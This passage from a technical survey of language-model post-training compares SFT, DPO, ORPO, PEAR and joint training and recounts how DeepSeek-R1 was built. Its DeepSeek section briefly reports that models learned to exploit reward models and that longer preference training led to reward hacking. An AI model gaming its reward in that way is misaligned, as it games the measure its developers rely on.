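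Held-out loss is also a poor guide if the SFT model is the final product. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained search agents and found that the loss was lowest after the first pass in 10 of 11 runs, while the best agent always came from the third pass or later. InstructGPT's SFT models showed the same pattern. These findings are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, who used the loss to predict what reinforcement learning would add. The best checkpoint therefore depends on whether reinforcement learning will follow.

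### Demonstrations that make a poor start

Fine-tuning can make a model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning in ways other than repetition. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) trained models to grade how natural an answer sounds to native speakers in 47 language varieties. The demonstrations contained only the correct grades, with no reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning encouraged the model to reason before grading. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with people on which of two answers was better, or that they were equal.

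| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| SFT | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 61.1% |

Llama4-Scout improved with SFT alone, but adding SFT before reinforcement learning did not make either model agree with people more often. It also made almost no difference after reinforcement learning on the other main measure, which scores the grades themselves. The researchers noticed that the fine-tuned models tended to copy the prompt's placeholder for the reasoning instead of writing any. Reinforcement learning can't favor better reasoning when every answer contains the same placeholder.

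Good demonstrations from a much stronger model can also be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to break a question into parts before searching. They fine-tuned three models on 4,500 successful searches, either by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or by a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to plan through reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the agents that had imitated the small model were on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate than those that had imitated the large one. For two of the three models, training also collapsed in several runs that started from the large model's demonstrations.

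Qian and colleagues' explanation is that the smaller models couldn't match the large model's style, so SFT left them in a state they couldn't improve from. The small teacher may also have been better at this task, since it had already been trained with the same planning reward. A stronger teacher can also help. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers gave DPO a much better starting point than SFT on GPT-4o-mini's.

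The same study shows that SFT doesn't always reduce variety. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began with an entropy of about 0.06 and never learned to plan from reinforcement learning alone. Qwen3-4B-Base's entropy instead climbed past 2.5 during training, and its output lost the required format and stopped earning reward. After SFT on the small model's searches, entropy was between 0.12 and 0.28 in all eight measured runs, and reinforcement learning worked. The aim is therefore a model that varies its answers within a usable range, and suitable demonstrations can raise or lower a model's entropy toward that range.

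### Remedies

#### Stopping SFT early

The simplest remedy is to do less SFT. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a project on mathematics for wireless communication, held-out loss during SFT fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71. Starting reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one, so the developers used an intermediate checkpoint from then on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from other work that several passes over the data help when SFT is the only stage, but that an early checkpoint can be a better start for reinforcement learning.

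About two passes over the data worked well in several of these experiments. Kang and colleagues' Mistral models stopped improving after two, and in Aphale and Liu's thorough evaluation, 1.9 passes gave the best final results for both DeepSeek and Qwen. The right number depends on the size of the dataset and the learning rate, so two is only a starting point for a search.

Stopping SFT too early can bring back the cold-start problem, where groups are uninformative because the model has had too little SFT rather than too much. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews studies in which SFT supplied abilities that reinforcement learning struggled to discover on hard problems.

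#### PEAR

Zhang and colleagues blame the poor starts on a mismatch. SFT trains on text that another model wrote, while reinforcement learning trains on what the model writes itself. If a demonstration takes a step that the model could follow up only in ways very unlike the demonstrator's, then learning to take that step leads it somewhere unhelpful. Their method, PEAR, therefore gives each token's loss a weight that depends on how plausible the model finds the rest of the demonstration:

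$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PEAR}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstrations. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.999, shrinks the weights of tokens far from the end. Training treats $G_t$ as a fixed number, so the model can't lower its loss by changing these token weights.

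Suppose two more tokens follow a token. The demonstrator gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing the model's probabilities by the demonstrator's and multiplying the ratios gives 0.12 / 0.72, so the earlier token counts about a sixth as much as in ordinary SFT. This technique, importance weighting, is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Products of many ratios can become extremely large or small, so in practice Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. A token then gets a very low weight only if the model assigns lower probabilities than the demonstrator did over a long stretch of the remaining text.

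Weighting each token by its own ratio, without regard to the tokens that follow, lowered the final mathematics score for three of the four sizes of Qwen3 tested, while PEAR raised it for all four. PEAR also beat DFT, which gives improbable tokens less weight.

After identical GRPO training, average accuracy on mathematics was higher with PEAR than with ordinary SFT for every model.

| Model | SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
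|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35% | 41% |

The model in the second row had the largest gains on single benchmarks, including a rise from 7% to 57% in pass@64 on the AIME 2024 competition. It had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and after ordinary SFT followed by GRPO, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 1%. Ordinary SFT had probably damaged the model. If so, much of PEAR's gain comes from avoiding that damage.

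In another test, the models trained on one collection of logic puzzles during SFT and a different one during GRPO. Compared with ordinary SFT, PEAR raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's final score from 13.1% to 38.3% and the 8-billion-parameter version's from 53.3% to 61.7%. Without SFT, the scores were 2.8% and 15.0%, so even ordinary SFT was far better than none.

A simpler method than PEAR may achieve some of its benefit. On the first collection of puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 30.0% after ordinary SFT and GRPO, 45.0% with PEAR, and 42.8% when SFT included a weak KL penalty toward a reference model. A penalty about 30 times as strong cut the score to 8.8%. But PEAR reached 68.8% when it gave each block of eight tokens a shared weight, which makes the weights less erratic. The scores move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles, so small differences mean little.

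PEAR requires the probability the demonstrator assigned to each token, which companies often don't release for their models. Using a related model's probabilities instead worked nearly as well. Human demonstrators have no such probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues tested PEAR only on demonstrations written by models.

#### Losses that preserve variety

Other methods change the SFT loss to preserve more variety. GEM replaces the usual loss with a game-theoretic one based on a reversed KL divergence, according to *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026). *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes GEM as helping later reinforcement learning. SED-SFT adds an entropy bonus only at selected tokens where there is room for alternatives. Chen, Liu and Meng report that this raised the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning by 2.06 points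 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.20 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

The effect of added variety depends on which tokens receive it. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a plain entropy bonus at every token raised entropy without improving pass@32. SFT doesn't test whether the model's new alternatives lead to correct answers, so the bonus may only add noise. The failure of label smoothing in Aphale and Liu's experiment fits this explanation. The paper's method, CurioSFT, raises entropy only at tokens where the model is already uncertain.

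*PriFT* (2026) uses the pretrained model's probabilities to guide SFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this led to an average mathematics score of 47.65 after reinforcement learning, about 5 points above the better of ordinary SFT and DFT. The same comparison suggests a drawback of DFT. Its model was stronger than the ordinary SFT model before reinforcement learning but gained less from it, especially in pass@16.

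Varied data may make new losses unnecessary. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* found that ordinary SFT generalized well when the prompts were diverse and the demonstrations included reasoning. But this result is about SFT alone, and a model that generalizes well isn't necessarily a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Does this apply to human preferences?

The calculation for uninformative groups depends on rewards being exactly 0 or 1. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so exact ties are rare. But if SFT has made the answers nearly identical, the differences between their scores will be small and may mostly be the reward model's errors. Versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation would magnify those errors to the size of a normal signal. A person comparing two nearly identical answers also chooses almost at random.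 A narrow SFT model should therefore be a problem for RLHF too, but the model might learn from noise instead of failing to learn.

No experiment has tested this directly by running RLHF with a learned reward model, starting from SFT models that differ in variety. Kang and colleagues leave DPO to future work, and Zhang and colleagues leave learned reward models to future work. Their closest test is on instruction following, where PEAR raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's final IF-Eval score from 37.3% to 57.7%. IF-Eval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The rewards in the MENLO experiment came from human ratings, but the model earned them by matching a known grade, so they were also checkable.

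DPO may react differently, because it can learn from stored pairs and doesn't need the current model to produce a good answer. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained models to find security vulnerabilities in code. More passes of SFT consistently improved the results of DPO and ORPO, a method that merges SFT with preference learning, but too many passes limited how much GRPO could improve the model. This result fits the idea that SFT harms later training mainly by narrowing the range of answers the model samples. However, finding vulnerabilities is a task with right answers, and Li and colleagues point out that elsewhere developers usually apply DPO to lightly trained SFT models.

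*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) provides some evidence for lighter SFT before DPO. On an instruction-following task, lowering the learning rate during SFT gave better models after DPO. Lowering the learning rate is different from making fewer passes over the data, so the two results may both be right.

Preference learning also reduces the variety of a model's outputs. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person who slightly prefers one of two synonyms. At the usual values of $\beta$, RLHF and DPO would make the model choose that word almost every time. Recipes such as Olmo 3's run DPO before reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so a model that is still varied after SFT may lose some of the variety that reinforcement learning depends on.

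## Preference optimization on the base model and single-stage training

Since demonstrations can pass on mistakes and make a model's answers less varied, a developer might want to do without them. DPO doesn't strictly need an SFT model. It can start from the base model, use that model as its reference, and learn only from stored comparisons. A developer can also combine SFT and preference optimization in a single stage. Experiments with both approaches mostly support keeping a separate but small SFT stage. These experiments trained models on stored data. Online reinforcement learning from a base model works differently because the model keeps learning from its own new answers.

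### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference learning. They worked mainly with the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget. For preference learning they used DPO and, in some runs, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

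With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, a larger share of comparisons usually gave better results, as long as some demonstrations remained. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations worked about as well as training on 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

These figures are calculated as if a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each math demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each comparison. For human labor, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. At realistic prices, the case for comparisons is therefore as strong or stronger. Spending mostly on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

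### Why DPO alone did badly at math

When the researchers ran DPO directly on base Llama models, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions hardly improved on any task. The 8-billion-parameter version eventually got better at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly better at math. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first improved results on GSM8K, the math test, by 15 to 20%.

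One test question shows the difference. Two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered this question after different kinds of training, and the average length of its answers to 50 such questions.

| Training | Answer to the question about boots | Average length (characters) |
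|---|---|---|
| None | "$200", with no working | 289 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | Right format, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| DPO on 10,000 examples | Numbered lines that repeat the same sum and never reach an answer | 568 |
| SFT on 1,000, then DPO on 9,000 | Correct steps and $104 | 446 |

Raghavendra and colleagues explain this by a mismatch in style. The preferred answers followed a fixed step-by-step format, while the base model often replied with a word or a phrase even when the prompt asked for steps. DPO penalizes large departures from the reference model, which in this case was the base model, and the base model gave the preferred format a low probability. A small number of demonstrations teaches the format, so DPO can then improve the reasoning. When the researchers checked 50 answers by hand, they found that DPO alone had encouraged some multistep reasoning but hadn't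 taught the exact format.

The penalty is probably a minor part of the explanation, because weakening it by lowering $\beta$ improved math scores only slightly. The researchers tried values below their usual 0.1, with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

Two details of the setup may matter more. Both answers in each math pair came from a model that had already learned the format from 1,000 demonstrations. Pairs whose answers share a format do little to teach that format, just as pairs whose answers take the same political stance do little to teach that stance. DPO's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's, which suits a model that needs only refinement but may be too low to teach a base model a new way of answering. A typical DPO recipe failed here, but one designed for base models might do better.

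### Tasks that need little or no SFT

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found a case where skipping SFT barely reduced accuracy. They trained GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.5% with DPO alone, 89.9% with SFT alone and 90.1% with both. They ran each setup once and don't treat the differences as significant.

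They suggest that DPO did well because the preferred answer was always the correct label and the rejected one the wrong label, so the comparisons contained the same information as demonstrations. The mathematics makes the point stronger. The loss that they give has no reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

With only two possible labels, $P_\theta(y_l \mid x) = 1 - P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, so at $\beta = 1$ the expression reduces to $-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes the shape of the loss but not the answer it favors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about open-ended tasks, where the model could write a vast number of answers that appear in neither half of a pair.

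Results on longer answers are mixed. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran several preference methods on base models with and without SFT, and used GPT-5-nano to compare the models' answers with human-written ones. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, skipping SFT raised DPO's win rate from 38.3% to 58.1% but lowered KTO's from 51.1% to 41.0%. SFT on Reddit summaries may have made the DPO model overfit to Reddit, but it's not clear why KTO would then benefit from SFT.

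On engineering questions, Llama with DPO won 60.7% of comparisons without SFT and 64.0% with it. OLMo-3-7B with DPO won 60.3% without SFT and 60.0% with it. The OLMo base model already won 60.7% before either recipe was applied, so neither improved its win rate. A base model that already answers in an acceptable style has less to gain from demonstrations, which fits the explanation for the math results.

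### ORPO: both stages in one loss

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) was an early attempt to merge the stages. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) began by observing that fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model only on the preferred answers from HH-RLHF made the rejected answers more probable too. SFT teaches the model to write dialogue, which includes the rejected answers, and nothing in the SFT loss directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

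ORPO adds a term that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer doesn't get a low value just for being long. The first term is SFT on the preferred answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. If $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the ratio is 1.5. The sigmoid of the ratio's logarithm is 0.6, and training raises this value toward 1.

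ORPO has no reference model, so it can't inherit faults from one, and it needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. But it also uses the preferred answers as demonstrations. If the preferred answer to a question about the South African president is well phrased but wrongly names Jacob Zuma, the supervised term in ORPO's loss trains the model to imitate that answer.

In the original 2024 results, Mistral 7B trained with ORPO scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, or 12.2% with a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr β, which other developers had made from the same base model with SFT and DPO, scored 11.0%. The difference between 11.0% and 11.3% is smaller than the standard error of about one point. In a more controlled test on HH-RLHF, a reward model scored the ORPO model's answers above those of a model trained with SFT and then DPO 41.7% of the time at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3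 billion.

Some of the baselines were weak, however. Llama-2 trained with SFT and DPO produced output that Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate. They took this as evidence for ORPO, but since DPO had worked for Zephyr, a problem with their setup seems more likely. ORPO's answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's, which could be a drawback if reinforcement learning follows.

Newer tests have been less favorable to ORPO. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) compared it with DPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. ORPO had a lower AlpacaEval 2 score in all nine combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, ORPO scored 12.9 and DPO scored 18.9. Training that model on another of the datasets took about 20% more computation with ORPO than with DPO, even though ORPO does not use a reference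 model.

ORPO did depend less than DPO on starting from an SFT model, which is one of its claimed advantages. DPO without SFT often did no better than SFT alone. Feng and Pilanci also propose COALA, which needs no reference model and often beat DPO. But COALA trains a small network on top of a frozen language model, so it doesn't test whether preference learning could teach a base model to write good answers from scratch.

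### Splitting the merged stages again

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether merging the stages was a good idea. They compared single-stage versions of ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, with versions that had a separate SFT stage. Unlike ORPO, ASFT raises the odds of the preferred answer and lowers those of the rejected one separately, without comparing them. All the models started as Llama 3.1 8B and learned only from UltraFeedback, so the two-stage models had no extra data. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each approach and let the single-stage methods train for up to two passes over the data, to keep the amount of training similar.

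| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO on the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then full ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then only ORPO's comparison term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| ASFT on the base model | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then full ASFT | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then only ASFT's comparison term | 16.4 | 10.6 |

Both methods improved only when training started from an SFT model and the second stage dropped its own SFT term. ORPO's comparison term then did about as well as DPO.

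Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the SFT term is redundant because the comparison term already contains it. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the probabilities of the two answers, ORPO's comparison term expands to

$$-\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l) + \log\big[P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\big]$$

and the first part is the SFT loss. In ASFT the last part is missing, so the argument works well there. In ORPO the last part can cancel the first. If $P_w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while $P_l$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the odds ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.7 and the comparison term improves, although the SFT loss gets worse.

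Redundancy also doesn't explain why the extra term did harm. More likely, the term keeps pulling the model back toward the preferred answers, while a comparison can make the model better than those answers, as in the delta learning experiments. If so, giving the comparison more weight should help. The merged methods did best with $\lambda$ at 1, the largest value the team tried, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

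Adding a strength parameter $\beta$ to the comparison terms, as in DPO, raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by a further 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT, in a setup with more SFT data. The main conclusion from the wider comparison of eight methods is that the choice of formula matters less than the methods' inventors claimed. With the 8-billion-parameter model, methods that compare two answers directly did better than those that score each answer separately, and other differences were small.

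Partial merging is still in use. *Keepace.ai* (2026) trains a model for sports and health advice by running SFT on Qwen3.5-27B and then DPO with an added SFT loss, to keep the model close to the tasks it had learned. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and an SFT loss guards against that. The results for ORPO and ASFT suggest that the SFT loss could also limit improvement, but those experiments didn't test it with DPO.

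### How much SFT is enough

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how much SFT a model needs before preference learning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a chat dataset, then applied each of the eight preference methods. Models fine-tuned on 5 to 10% of it reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score of models fine-tuned on the full dataset. Below 5%, DPO and a related method that also uses a reference model did better than most of the others.

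A tenth of UltraChat is still about 21,000 conversations, far more than the 1,000 demonstrations that were enough to make DPO work on math. One likely reason is that the math model had to learn only a single format, while AlpacaEval 2 covers many kinds of request. The math percentage is also a share of all the training examples, whereas the UltraChat percentage is a share of the demonstrations alone. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, so 5 to 10% of UltraChat is roughly 15 to 25% of all the examples in that experiment. This is close to 25%, the smallest nonzero share in the main budget experiments and often the best one there.

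Neither study establishes the minimum amount of SFT needed in general. The team tuned the settings of each preference method on models that had seen all of UltraChat, and different settings might suit a model with less SFT. Language models judged the chat answers, and they may overlook rare mistakes that a longer SFT stage would have prevented. The finding is still useful to a developer who worries about bad demonstrations, because if a few thousand demonstrations provide most of the benefit of SFT, people can check them much more carefully than they could check 200,000.

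### Joint training on demonstrations and comparisons

ORPO takes its demonstrations from the preference pairs. Joint training can use two separate datasets, and the main argument for it is that training in sequence makes a model forget. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, define the goal as a low value of

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

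where $\lambda$ sets how much each loss matters. Sequential training lowers one loss at a time, and whatever it gains on the second can cost it some of what it gained on the first.

They proved that for some datasets, the final model stays a fixed distance from the best possible compromise, however long each stage lasts. The proof assumes that training adjusts only the model's final layer and that the inputs to that layer have a limited size. It shows only that such datasets exist, so typical ones may behave differently. It also covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. Developers use that order when they teach new tasks to a finished assistant, but this report is about SFT followed by preference learning.

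Computing both losses at every step would be a remedy, but it made training more than 50% slower in tests by Fernando and colleagues. They therefore propose two methods that need less computation. ALRIGHT picks one loss at random at each step, choosing DPO with probability $\lambda$. They proved that its distance from the best compromise shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. MAXRIGHT instead optimizes whichever loss has the larger weighted gap from its best value. Estimating those best values takes two extra training runs.

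They tested the methods on Llama 3 8B with demonstrations written by GPT-4 and comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4-Turbo judged the trained models' answers against answers from that dataset. The models trained in sequence won 57% to 66% of the time, depending on how they divided the training. The models trained jointly won 82% to 88% of the time, and the methods that save compute did about as well as computing both losses. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, every model scored 72% to 76%.

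The gap in win rates is large, but it isn't conclusive for the usual pipeline, where SFT comes first. The theory and the detailed analysis of a smaller model both put SFT last, and a final round of imitation would be expected to weaken what a model learned from comparisons.

#### When forgetting is useful

Joint training is also suitable only if the model should retain what the demonstrations teach. Suppose every demonstration answers "Zuma", every comparison ranks "Ramaphosa" above "Zuma", and the reference model gives each answer half the time. With equal loss weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the joint loss is lowest when the model answers "Ramaphosa" only about 6% of the time. Giving DPO nine times the weight of SFT raises this to about 45%.

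The imbalance arises because DPO's gradient with respect to the log-odds is at most $\beta$ times its loss weight, while SFT's can reach its full loss weight. If SFT came first and then stopped, DPO would keep making "Ramaphosa" more likely as long as training continued. Real datasets seldom contain the same prompt in both the demonstrations and the preference data, so the conflict will usually be milder. But joint training protects whatever is in the demonstrations, including their mistakes.

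*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) mentions two other proposed ways to limit forgetting. One averages the parameters of the models from before and after preference learning. The other, unified fine-tuning, treats instruction tuning and preference learning as a single objective. Merging two models did not reduce forgetting in the paper's own experiments.

### Proofs that each stage undoes the other

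Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that interference is unavoidable in either order. Their first theorem covers SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It assumes that the SFT model matches the demonstrations exactly, that reinforcement learning reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, and that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution. Using the closed-form solution, they show that the SFT loss then changes by

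$$C_1(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{demo}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)]\right] \ge 0$$

where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. The change is zero only if, for each prompt, all the demonstrated answers earn the same reward.

The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it counts any rise in SFT loss as damage, and the loss can rise even when the model's answers improve. A model that matches the demonstrations exactly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its answer probabilities raises the loss. Suppose nine demonstrations in ten give the correct answer, Ramaphosa, and one gives Zuma. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, reinforcement learning raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 98.5%. The SFT loss rises from 0.33 to 0.43, because the model now gives the wrong answer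 less often than the demonstrations do.

The second theorem is that SFT lowers the reward when it follows reinforcement learning. It assumes that reinforcement learning has reached a local maximum of the reward, that SFT moves the model away by some minimum amount but not too far, and that the reward falls at least in proportion to the distance moved. The conclusion nearly restates these assumptions. The assumptions also don't fit the KL-penalized objective well, because its optimum usually falls short of the highest reward, so a later stage could still raise the reward.

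To test the theorems, Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. After SFT, they ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one. The SFT loss rose immediately and ended higher than the base model's. This confirms that the model moved away from the demonstrations, but a higher loss does not necessarily mean worse judgments.

In the reverse order, the reward dropped sharply when SFT began. The final model was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the base model before either stage. It is odd that training on correct labels left the model less accurate than when it started. SFT might also have lowered accuracy if applied directly to the base model, in which case the cause was this SFT run rather than the order of the stages. The experiment used a single small model on a task with two possible answers, so it is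 weak evidence about how preference learning and SFT interact in an assistant.

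## Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Online reinforcement learning can also start from a base model. The model then learns from its own answers, so it doesn't pick up a labeler's or teacher's mistakes through SFT. But it can improve only if the base model already produces good answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

Some early RLHF work used few demonstrations or none. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human comparisons to train GPT-2 for summarization and stylistic continuation, work that InstructGPT later built on. Their main summarization models were given no example summaries and mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, which labelers rated highly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022)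 came closer to a general assistant. They started with a prompt containing only 14 sample conversations with a helpful assistant, trained the model to behave as if that prompt were always present, and then applied RLHF.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known attempt to do without demonstrations came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model could discover, partly because people's written solutions often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work.

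Each question went into the same short template, which described "a conversation between User and Assistant" in which the assistant thinks first and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The template contained no worked example and no advice on how to reason.

A program computed the reward by adding two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. It checked answers against a known solution or, for code, by running tests. The team avoided reward models at this stage because it had seen language models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

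DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.001, nominally a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and every 400 steps the current model replaced the reference model. The base model therefore influenced the outcome almost entirely through the answers it could sample.

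Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors. Without being taught to by demonstrations, the model also extended its reasoning from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

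The starting score of 15.6% helps explain why training worked. If the model had solved every problem at that rate, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would have contained no correct answer. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share was probably higher. Still, this base model had no serious cold-start problem, though a much weaker one might have.

#### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

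DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and the reward did not penalize mixing them. The training also covered only tasks with checkable answers, so the model remained weak at following instructions and at general chat.

To train the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and began with SFT on a few thousand demonstrations. They describe the motivation as "primarily product-driven", since users find reasoning easier to follow when it is in one language and the first person. They also acknowledge that this style may make people trust the model more than they should.

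Most of the content of these demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. SFT therefore mainly taught the new model how to present reasoning that R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning.

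Three more stages followed. The first was reinforcement learning on reasoning, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. The second was a much larger round of SFT, with about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek-R1. These examples included writing and other non-reasoning tasks. The last stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table shows scores after each stage.

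| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Small SFT | Reasoning RL | Large SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
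| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

A few thousand demonstrations doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score and raised IF-Eval by 25 points compared with R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then restored most of the lost mathematics performance but barely improved chat. The largest gains in chat came in the final stage, which used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps because longer training on them led to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward was based on 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than directly by humans.

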